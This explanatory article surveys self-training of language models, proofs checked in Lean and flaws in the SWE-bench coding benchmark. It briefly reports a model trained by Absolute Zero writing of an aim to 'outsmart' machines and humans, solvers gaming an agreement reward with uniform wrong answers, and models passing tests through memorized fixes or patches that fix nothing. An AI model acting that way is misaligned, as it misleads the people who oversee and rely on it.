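The training gives a model two jobs. As the proposer it writes a problem, and as the solver it attempts the problem several times. A verifier then marks each attempt. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for problems of suitable difficulty. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common rule for the proposer:

reward = 1 − s, if some attempts succeed and some fail

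where s is the share of attempts that succeed. If two attempts out of eight are correct, the reward is 0.75. Problems that the solver always or never gets right typically earn nothing, because the solver has either mastered them already or may be facing something impossible. *Dr. Zero* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, gives the highest reward when exactly one attempt succeeds.

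Researchers often call this kind of training self-play, but Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that it is not a zero-sum game and compare it to a curriculum that the model writes for itself. Still, the solver's success rate during training is about as uninformative as a win rate in zero-sum self-play, because the problems get harder as the solver improves.

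### Absolute Zero: Python checks the answers

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained models on problems about short Python programs. Each problem involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. For example, a program that sorts a list and drops the first number turns [3, 1, 2] into [2, 3]. The model practised three kinds of task:

- **Deduction:** The solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output.
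- **Abduction:** The solver sees the program and the output, and looks for an input. Any input that gives the right output counts, so [2, 3, 1] would be as good as [3, 1, 2].
- **Induction:** The solver sees several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program that fits them. Python also tests the program on hidden pairs, so a program that merely lists the known answers fails.

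Before a deduction or abduction problem enters training, Python runs the program to check that it finishes without an error, uses no package on a list of risky ones and gives the same output twice. Python, not the proposer, computes the correct output, so the model can influence which questions it practises but cannot make a wrong answer count as right.

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three public programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average scores in percent for them and some of the comparison models.

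| Starting model | Further training | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 mathematics problems | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 programming problems | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
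| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |

The most impressive result is the transfer to mathematics, where the coding model gained 15.2 points without practising on any mathematics benchmark problems. Its overall score of 50.4 was the highest of any 7B model in the comparison. Training on 22,000 programming problems selected by people raised the same model's mathematics score by only 4.6 points.

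However, training the plain Qwen2.5-7B on human-selected mathematics problems worked better than training it with Absolute Zero. The Absolute Zero score of 46.8 is also almost the same as the score of the Instruct version, which was trained in the ordinary way to follow instructions. As in *SPIRAL*, part of the gain may come from learning to work through a task and give a usable answer.

Training the proposer to write better problems helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the plain model reached 45.4, so training the proposer accounted for 1.4 points of the 7-point gain. Removing two of the three kinds of task had a larger effect, lowering the score to 43.3. Larger coding models gained more from the method, improving by 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

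Python checks the answers but not the reasoning behind them. A Llama model trained this way produced text giving its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Because of this, Zhao and colleagues call for human oversight of such training.

### R-Zero and self-rewarding models: the model judges itself

R-Zero applies the same idea to mathematics problems in ordinary language, where no program can work out the correct answer. It starts with two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that training treats as correct. If p is the share of answers that match the label, the Challenger's reward is

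1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble one another. The reward is highest, at 1, when half the answers agree, and falls to 0.2 when nine out of ten agree.

This rule rewards the Challenger for finding questions that split the Solver's votes, which are the questions on which a majority vote is least reliable. It also cannot distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous one. According to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling Tencent's R-Zero shows how LLMs can train themselves*, the share of correct labels fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. These figures are approximate, because another language model, such as GPT-4, judged the labels. Still, by the third round, more than a third of the answers the Solver was rewarded for matching were apparently wrong. Chengsong Huang, one of R-Zero's developers, acknowledged that this is a fundamental problem for such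 methods.

Imperfect labels can still be useful. *R-Zero* (2025) reports that Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. The benchmark answers are fixed, so the Solver's votes could not affect them.

Self-rewarding models grade their own answers, often too generously. In *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), models scored their own answers from 1 to 10, and every model's most common score was 10.

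### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues measure how much a model can gain from its own judgement. The model writes many answers, judges each one and keeps those it considers good. The generation-verification gap is

average score of the answers it keeps − average score of all its answers

In one example, a babysitter earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model gives five answers, three of which correctly say $10, so its accuracy is 60%. It then judges its own answers and keeps two of the correct ones and one of the wrong ones. The kept answers are 66.7% accurate, a gap of 6.7 percentage points. Training on them should improve the model's accuracy by about that much. If the gap is zero, the kept answers are no more accurate than the rest, so the model has nothing to learn from them.

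Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models, using 128 answers per question:

- **Size:** The smallest models had no positive gap with nearly any way of judging, even though they answered some questions correctly.
- **Type of task:** The gap was below one point on trivia questions, probably because a model that doesn't know a fact can't recognise it either. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of them and had a gap of 17 points.
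- **Choice of judge:** A stronger judge widened the gap. Qwen-2 7B had a gap of 2.0 points on school mathematics when it judged its own answers, and 5.3 when the 72B model judged them.

They then repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training. The gap shrank to almost zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. In the first round, the 7B and 14B models gained more than the gap predicted. The extra gain came from learning to put their answers in the format the test required, not from better judgement.

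Song and colleagues also tracked pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is correct. Over successive rounds, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The model became more likely to get a question right on the first attempt, but no longer found some correct answers it had previously found only occasionally. The researchers think it may have converged on wrong answers to some questions because it failed to identify rare correct ones.

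### Filtering the problems

A shrinking gap would make training level off, but training can also make the model worse. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of this decline by separately changing two parts of a loop like Absolute Zero's, using Qwen3-4B-Base.

Pu and colleagues varied two parts of the training setup, using Python programs and also a simple arithmetic language in which every valid problem has exactly one whole-number answer. The first part was the filter that decides which problems enter training. With the filter on, a program had to run and give the same output twice. With it off, the software accepted anything it could read as a problem. The second part was the solver's reward, which was based either on Python checking each answer or on the share of the solver's 16 answers that agreed with one another.

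| Filter | Solver's reward | Accuracy on Python | Accuracy on the simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Python or interpreter checks answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement among answers | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Python or interpreter checks answers | 0.2–0.6% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement among answers | 0.2–0.7% | 18–38% |

The filter mattered far more than the reward. With it, a solver that never saw a correct answer did almost as well as one graded by Python. All the Python runs collapsed when the filter was removed, including those graded by Python. The proposer had started to write programs whose output depended on things like the order in which Python happened to store a set, so there was no stable answer to learn. This could not happen in the simple language, where graded solvers stayed near their starting level.

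The solvers rewarded for agreement collapsed for another reason. A solver can earn the full reward by always giving the same answer, right or wrong, and within about 200 steps the answers in the Python runs agreed almost completely and were almost never correct. Training collapsed even faster when Python helped the proposer judge difficulty, because well-formed problems were the easiest to agree on.

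These results do not show that a model can do without an outside check, because the filter runs the programs and so still relies on Python to determine which questions have a definite answer. In R-Zero, nothing outside the model checks whether its questions make sense.

Pu and colleagues also let some faulty programs through the filter. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on separate test problems barely changed. When 40% got through, accuracy on problems like those in training fell to 0.4%, but this drop did not show in an average that included other kinds of problems, which was 32.9%, slightly above its starting value.

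### Collapse with a working checker

Checking every answer correctly does not guarantee stable training either. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5 models on a fixed collection of competitive programming problems, and a program marked each solution right or wrong. In one run, the 7B model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in 50 training steps, then fell to almost zero by step 200. Shorter runs with several random starts and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall.

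The problems stayed the same throughout and the grading program measured the decline accurately, so neither bad questions nor wrong labels can explain the collapse. Lin attributes it to training for too long on one score. Early steps strengthen useful habits the model already has, and later steps narrow its behaviour to a few brittle patterns. Stopping each stage of training early and keeping the best version raised the final success rate from 11.8% to 22.2%. A training method that compares each solution with others to the same problem reached 20.7%, although the score still fell by about 17 points from its peak within a typical stage.

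Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, found a slower decline in R-Zero. They ran it for 15 rounds on Qwen3-4B-Base and measured accuracy on separate mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked in round 4 and began to decline clearly in round 9. The researchers tried to predict this with what they call learnable information gain. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round. They then calculate

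gain = difficulty of predicting the new round's text − difficulty of predicting the old round's text

A gain near zero means that the new round contains little that the previous one did not. In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. Four better-known warning signs, including the variety of the generated text, fluctuated without giving a clear signal. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row.

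This could save computing, but it measures only whether the text is new. Original nonsense would also score well because it would be hard to predict. Only tests on mathematics problems with known answers showed that the model had got worse.

### Amplification and compounding

Even successful training may only make a model better at producing answers it could already find. Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, says that self-training *amplifies* when it makes rare correct answers more common. It *compounds* when each round's gain is bigger than the last, or when the model solves problems that the original could not solve even with many attempts.

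Pass@k can separate the two. If a model has a probability q of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − q)^k

In an invented example, the original model's success rate is 10% on half of a test's problems and 2% on the other half. Training raises the first rate to 50% but lowers the second to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Original model | Trained model |
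|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 25% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 64 | 86% | 50% |

With one attempt per problem, the trained model does four times as well as the original, and it is still ahead with eight. With 64 attempts, the original solves many more problems, a loss that testing only one attempt per problem would not show.

Strozzi looked for this pattern in tasks with an exact checker. A model saw two examples of a change to a piece of text, such as a name or a date, and had to write a short program that made the same change. An interpreter tested the program on further examples, and the output had to match exactly. Software created new tasks by writing random programs, running them and recording the results. The model, a compressed version of Qwen3-4B, then trained on its own programs that had passed. No stronger model helped at any stage, so any new ability had to come from the loop.

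Before training, at least one of the model's eight attempts was correct on 46.7% of the easier test tasks. In the first detailed run, the first round of self-training added 6.4 points and the second added 2.3. On harder tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 3.9 points. Across four separate training runs, Strozzi found that the gains slowed as the room for improvement shrank. In all four, the trained model did better than the original with eight attempts per task but worse with 64, which fits Strozzi's definition of amplification.

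The result matches Song and colleagues' finding that pass@k falls for large k, even though their models judged their own answers and Strozzi's interpreter made no mistakes. A faulty judge is therefore not the only reason self-training narrows a model's range, since even an accurate checker can't reward a correct answer that the model never writes.

Amplification is still useful, because a person who asks a model for a program usually wants it to work the first time and may have no exact way to choose the best of 64 attempts. But the improvement has a limit, and the single-attempt score does not show what that limit is.

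It is unclear how widely the ceiling applies, since the evidence is limited to four runs of one small model for a few rounds, as Strozzi acknowledges. Strozzi cites a study by Yue and colleagues that found the same crossover in several families of models trained by reinforcement learning, but also a method called ProRL that appears to have exceeded the ceiling. ProRL trained a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks, and the trained model solved some problems that the original had failed at every number of attempts tried. Strozzi warns that such failures can be misleading, since a model that fails a problem in a few attempts may solve it with more.

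### Closed loops and independent tests

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a mathematical reason why a loop needs something from outside. Suppose a model produces text with distribution Q, and its successor, with distribution R, trains only to imitate that text. The successor's expected error is

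H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

The successor cannot change H(Q), the unpredictability of the original model's text. D(Q‖R) measures how much the successor differs from the original and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. In practice, each generation trains on a limited sample, so rare kinds of text also tend to disappear over time.

Zenil and colleagues compare this closed loop with one in which a game's rules, a proof checker or an experiment determines what is kept. In the second kind of loop, the model can still generate nearly all the training material, as AlphaZero did. They also describe a third, in which a system builds explicit explanations, such as programs or equations, and tests their consequences.

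Training can use a smaller share of outside information each round and still remove a language model's original error, as long as the share doesn't shrink too fast. In a simple mathematical model, a fraction a of each round's training comes from an outside source and the rest from the language model itself. If a is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on in successive rounds, the original error shrinks toward zero. If a is 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of it remains.

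The paper's full title also claims that self-improvement and the singularity, a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI, "are not near without symbolic model synthesis". This is the authors' position and does not follow from the comparison of loops, which gives no timetable. They define symbolic model synthesis to include any neural network that builds and tests programs or equations, and they say that leading developers already use such methods. They measured how well 26 language models predict sequences of digits, not whether AI can improve AI.

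### Finding problems worth learning from

An outside checker prevents wrong answers from entering training as correct ones, and if it also filters the problems, it can exclude questions with no definite answer. It does not ensure a steady supply of useful problems. In Pu and colleagues' stable runs, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. Learning then slowed as the solver went back over old problems, and finally stopped. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposed problems were entering the training set. Loosening the filter did not help, and the researchers suggest occasionally adding problems from outside.

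Strozzi's gains slowed even though the software could make as many valid tasks as the experiment needed, so the number of valid problems is not the only limit. Chojecki (2025), in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, advises developers whose training has levelled off to strengthen the verifier instead of the generator. This makes sense for a model that grades itself, but Strozzi's interpreter was already exact.

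Several methods bring in new material instead:

- *SPICE* (2025) has a Challenger write questions based on a large collection of documents, and reports better results than self-play without them. The documents give the Challenger information that the solver may lack. They don't check answers as exactly as Python does, because a model still has to interpret the text.
- *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the Challenger a few human-written examples, and trains on problems of medium difficulty from both sources.
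- *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) starts with a small set of easy problems with known answers, and then has the model label harder ones. Its labels became more accurate over three rounds, the opposite of what happened in R-Zero. With known answers for only 10% of the problems, it outperformed ordinary training with answers for all of them.

*CompassPlay* revises the proposer's reward to depend on how a problem changes the solver, not only on how difficult the problem is. This better fits the proposer's purpose, since a hard problem may teach the solver nothing useful. The paper tests this reward on Python tasks and on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Formal mathematics also has many problems that people already want to solve, so a model working in it does not have to invent all its own.

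## Formal mathematics: proofs checked by a computer

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, and other mathematicians check them by reading. A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. AI developers mostly use Lean, which Microsoft began developing in the early 2010s. Lean checks proofs about as exactly as the rules of chess decide who won a game, and people already want answers to many of the problems it can check.

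### How Lean checks a proof

*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the system's chief architect, uses the theorem that the square of an odd number is odd. Lean first needs a definition: a number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. It then displays a goal, here "if n is odd, then n × n is odd". The user enters commands called tactics, and each one changes the goal:

1. Assume that n is odd, so that n = 2k + 1.
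2. Substitute this into the goal, which becomes finding a number m such that (2k + 1)(2k + 1) = 2m + 1.
3. Propose m = 2k² + 2k.
4. Have Lean check the arithmetic. Both sides equal 4k² + 4k + 1, so no goal remains.

The tactics build a complete proof, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks it. If a faulty tactic produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The kernel also rejects invalid proofs of true statements. For example, trying to prove that 3 is odd with k = 2 fails because 2 × 2 + 1 is 5.

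Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages because the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

### AlphaProof and the 2024 Olympiad

AlphaProof treats proving a theorem as a single-player game. The position is the list of remaining goals and the facts available for proving them, a move is a tactic, and the program wins when no goals remain and Lean accepts the proof. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how AlphaProof combines a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. The program searches over possible proof steps and uses every proof that Lean verifies to reinforce the model.

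AlphaProof had no opponent that improved alongside it, so it needed many problems of varying difficulty. People had written too few formal proofs to provide these problems, so DeepMind trained a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Over several weeks, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove millions of statements.

Mistakes in translation probably did little harm at this stage, because AlphaProof could still learn from a valid proof of a mistranslated problem. If the translated statement was false, AlphaProof could disprove it. In R-Zero, by contrast, a wrong label meant that the model was rewarded for a wrong answer.

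People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, into a formal language by hand to avoid mistranslation. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants solved, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Two prominent mathematicians marked the solutions by the contest's rules. Together the systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

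AlphaProof could not influence Lean's verdict or the choice of problems, but the comparison with students was less strict. Students have two sessions of four and a half hours, while the systems took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest on self-generated variations of the problems. In the online discussion *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (Wieser, 2024), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether the result could count as a silver medal, since students would also have solved more with three days. The systems did not solve the two combinatorics problems.

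In 2025, models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI's model worked within the students' time limits, without tools, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the results revealed little new ability, because the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and the sixth was far harder.

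### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Research problems are a harder test because they have no known answer. In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the proof and another 17 to write it in Lean and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

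On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems, so the published results cover about 9% of them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day and also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on.

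About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did (Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Three papers are too few to estimate an error rate, but they illustrate the kind of mistake that Lean catches and that a model writing in ordinary language can carry from one paper into the next.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Those failures would show which kinds of problem the model finds hard. They would not cast doubt on the proofs that Lean checked, because the number of failed attempts doesn't affect whether a proof is valid. Publishing only the apparent successes is more of a concern for the unchecked manuscripts, since a proof with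 a subtle error can look like a success.

Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because they were very specific or contradicted what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer *Scientific American*'s question about this. An open problem is a good reference point when people have tried and failed to solve it, but if the model posed the problem, people may never have tried.

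### A worked example: the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even numbers, every point where the zeta function equals zero has real part ½. If true, this conjecture, known as the Riemann hypothesis, would tightly limit how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from mathematicians' estimates.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had developed with the company's Claude model. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics, which human experts vet. The volunteers made four checks:

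1. **The statement is right.** Mathlib already contained the hypothesis, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof file.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put Mathlib's version in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
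4. **The proof is valid.** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

The final checks ran on the exported file, which cannot execute code, so malicious code in the original could not have affected them. Claude helped write the proof but had no control over the statement being proved or the checkers. This makes the result unusually reliable external evidence, even though no person has read the whole proof.

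### What a Lean check leaves open

A Lean check establishes that the conclusion follows from the formal statement's assumptions and Lean's basic axioms. It does not establish that the formal statement says what its author meant. Buzzard, who runs the Xena Project, gives a flawed version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would therefore reject any proof of it. An error that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If a theorem began "for every natural number n below 0", Lean would accept a one-line proof, because there are no such numbers.

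Such mismatches occur in published work. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean theorem is a lesser corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

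In the Yang–Mills case, the difficulty was how much the checked statement established. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics, and described this as part of one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the released Lean code proves only "weak existence". Under the official problem description, this does not count as a solution unless further properties of the theory are also proved.

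Checking the statement can take a lot of work. The AI company Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made it false. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues warn that a rushed attempt would probably do lasting damage.

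A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial, with a proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked for the argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, so the code passed the check although the submitted argument was wrong.

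They found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another function, but the corresponding Lean lemma needs m + 5. The Lean lemma is weaker because it assumes more. This does not undermine the main theorem, which the Lean code proves with its own argument. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen himself thinks the code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

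Lean also cannot determine whether a result matters. Buzzard looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest and only one verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

Understanding can also lag behind proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages and that he does not yet understand all the arguments. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay institute will consider the prize only after the proof is published, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

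### The verifier's law

Several researchers have argued that AI advances fastest where answers are easy to check. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote in a 2001 note on verification that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it reliable only to the extent that it can check that knowledge itself. Otherwise, people have to check it, which limits the system to a size they can manage.

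In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He named five conditions that make a task verifiable. Lean proofs meet most of them:

| Wei's condition | Proofs in Lean |
|---|---|
| People agree on what a good solution is | Yes, once they agree on the formal statement |
| Checking is fast | Yes for short proofs; a proof of millions of lines needs powerful machines |
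| Many solutions can be checked at once | Yes, as in AlphaProof's training on millions of statements |
| The check closely tracks quality | Yes for validity, but not for importance or clarity |
| The check can rank solutions by degree | No, because Lean accepts a proof or rejects it |

The last condition matters because a model that fails every attempt at a hard problem gets no feedback on which attempt came closest. AlphaProof dealt with this by training on easier problems and, during the Olympiad, on variations of the contest problems.

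The progress from three Olympiad problems in 2024 to the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 fits the law well. But easy checking was not enough by itself. The two Olympiad problems AlphaProof failed to solve were no harder to check than the three it solved. Lean had existed for about a decade before AlphaProof, and *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) notes that until very recently, writing formal proofs was extremely tedious. AlphaProof also needed a large supply of problems and a language model that could suggest sensible steps.

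It is also unclear how much of the later progress came from training with Lean. In 2024, Lemmata's *AlphaProof and the IMO* suggested that the formal verifier might make AlphaProof easier to scale. The following year, general models won gold at the IMO with proofs in ordinary language, graded by humans. Harmonic's Aristotle, which used Lean, also reached gold. OpenAI formalised its Navier–Stokes proof after finding it, so Lean served at least as a final check. The company has not released the model, which may have been trained with Lean, ordinary problems with known answers, or both.

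The case therefore supports a weaker version of the law. Checkable answers help AI improve and make its progress much easier to confirm, but they do not alone determine how fast AI improves.

### Whether the gains reach work that Lean cannot check

Some skill clearly transfers between ordinary language and Lean. In an earlier talk, de Moura described how a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input. This shows general ability carrying over to formal proof, but the question here is whether skill carries over in the other direction.

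There is less evidence that gains in mathematics carry over to other work. In the Absolute Zero and GlyphBench comparisons, models trained on mathematics made modest gains on programming and short reasoning puzzles. These models were small, they trained on problems with known answers rather than on Lean proofs, and all the tests had definite answers. The results therefore provide little evidence about tasks such as choosing a research question or explaining an idea.

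The same model found the results in the October manuscripts and wrote the papers, which allows a rough comparison of its mathematics and its exposition. The exposition was much less reliable than the best of the mathematics. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he read cited other people's work better than he had seen before. These are a few readers' impressions, and the papers may have been hard to follow partly because the mathematics was hard.

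Explanations may improve as developers start working on them. According to Woit, other groups had AI agents writing explanations of the proof within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code. Lean can check the code, but physicists and mathematicians will have to judge whether the explanations help them understand the proof.

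## Software engineering: test scores compared with useful work

Hardly any software comes with a Lean proof that it is correct, so programmers usually test a program by running it on examples and checking the results. Code that passes these tests can still be wrong, or so untidy that nobody wants to maintain it. Researchers can therefore compare automatic test scores directly with the judgement of the people who would have to use the code.

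### How SWE-bench scores a model

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark of real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a bug report or feature request that the project's developers had already resolved. The outline below follows OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

1. The model receives the text of the report and the project's code as it stood before the fix.
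2. It writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
3. Software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is gone. The other checks that everything that worked before still works.
4. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

The projects' own developers wrote the tests, and the model never sees them, so it cannot influence what counts as success. Some tasks in the first version were unfair because the tests required something the description left out. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 for a cleaner version, SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became standard in announcements of new models. By February 2026 the best result was 80.9%, only six points higher than six months earlier.

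### Faulty tests and leaked solutions

OpenAI then examined 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the original patch fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one.

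About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%, so the best models had almost no room left to show improvement.

Some models also passed tasks they should have failed. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require an `edit_only` setting that the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included a note that Django, the project the task comes from, had probably added this setting in a later version.

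Models probably got such knowledge from their training data, since the projects and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's identification number. SWE-bench Verified was no longer a proper hidden test because the models had seen some of the answers, even though they had never seen the tests.

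OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents working with a human reviewer judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation.

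Broken tasks can raise or lower a score. Overly strict tests reject good patches, while tests that check too little accept incomplete ones. The engineers found the second fault in 9.4% of the tasks. If 30% of tasks are broken and a model passes 80%, at least 10% of all tasks must be both broken and passed, so the score is not simply an underestimate.

SWE-bench scores can still distinguish weak models from strong ones. But in late 2026, a lead of a few points among the top models could come entirely from faulty tests or memorized fixes. OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

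### Patches that maintainers would accept

Even a sound test checks only whether the code works. Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, to review 296 AI-written patches for the benchmark's tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

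The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. For comparison, METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had originally accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below their test score, or 35 points without the adjustment. Some rejected patches had poor style, some broke other code, and some passed every test without fixing the reported problem.

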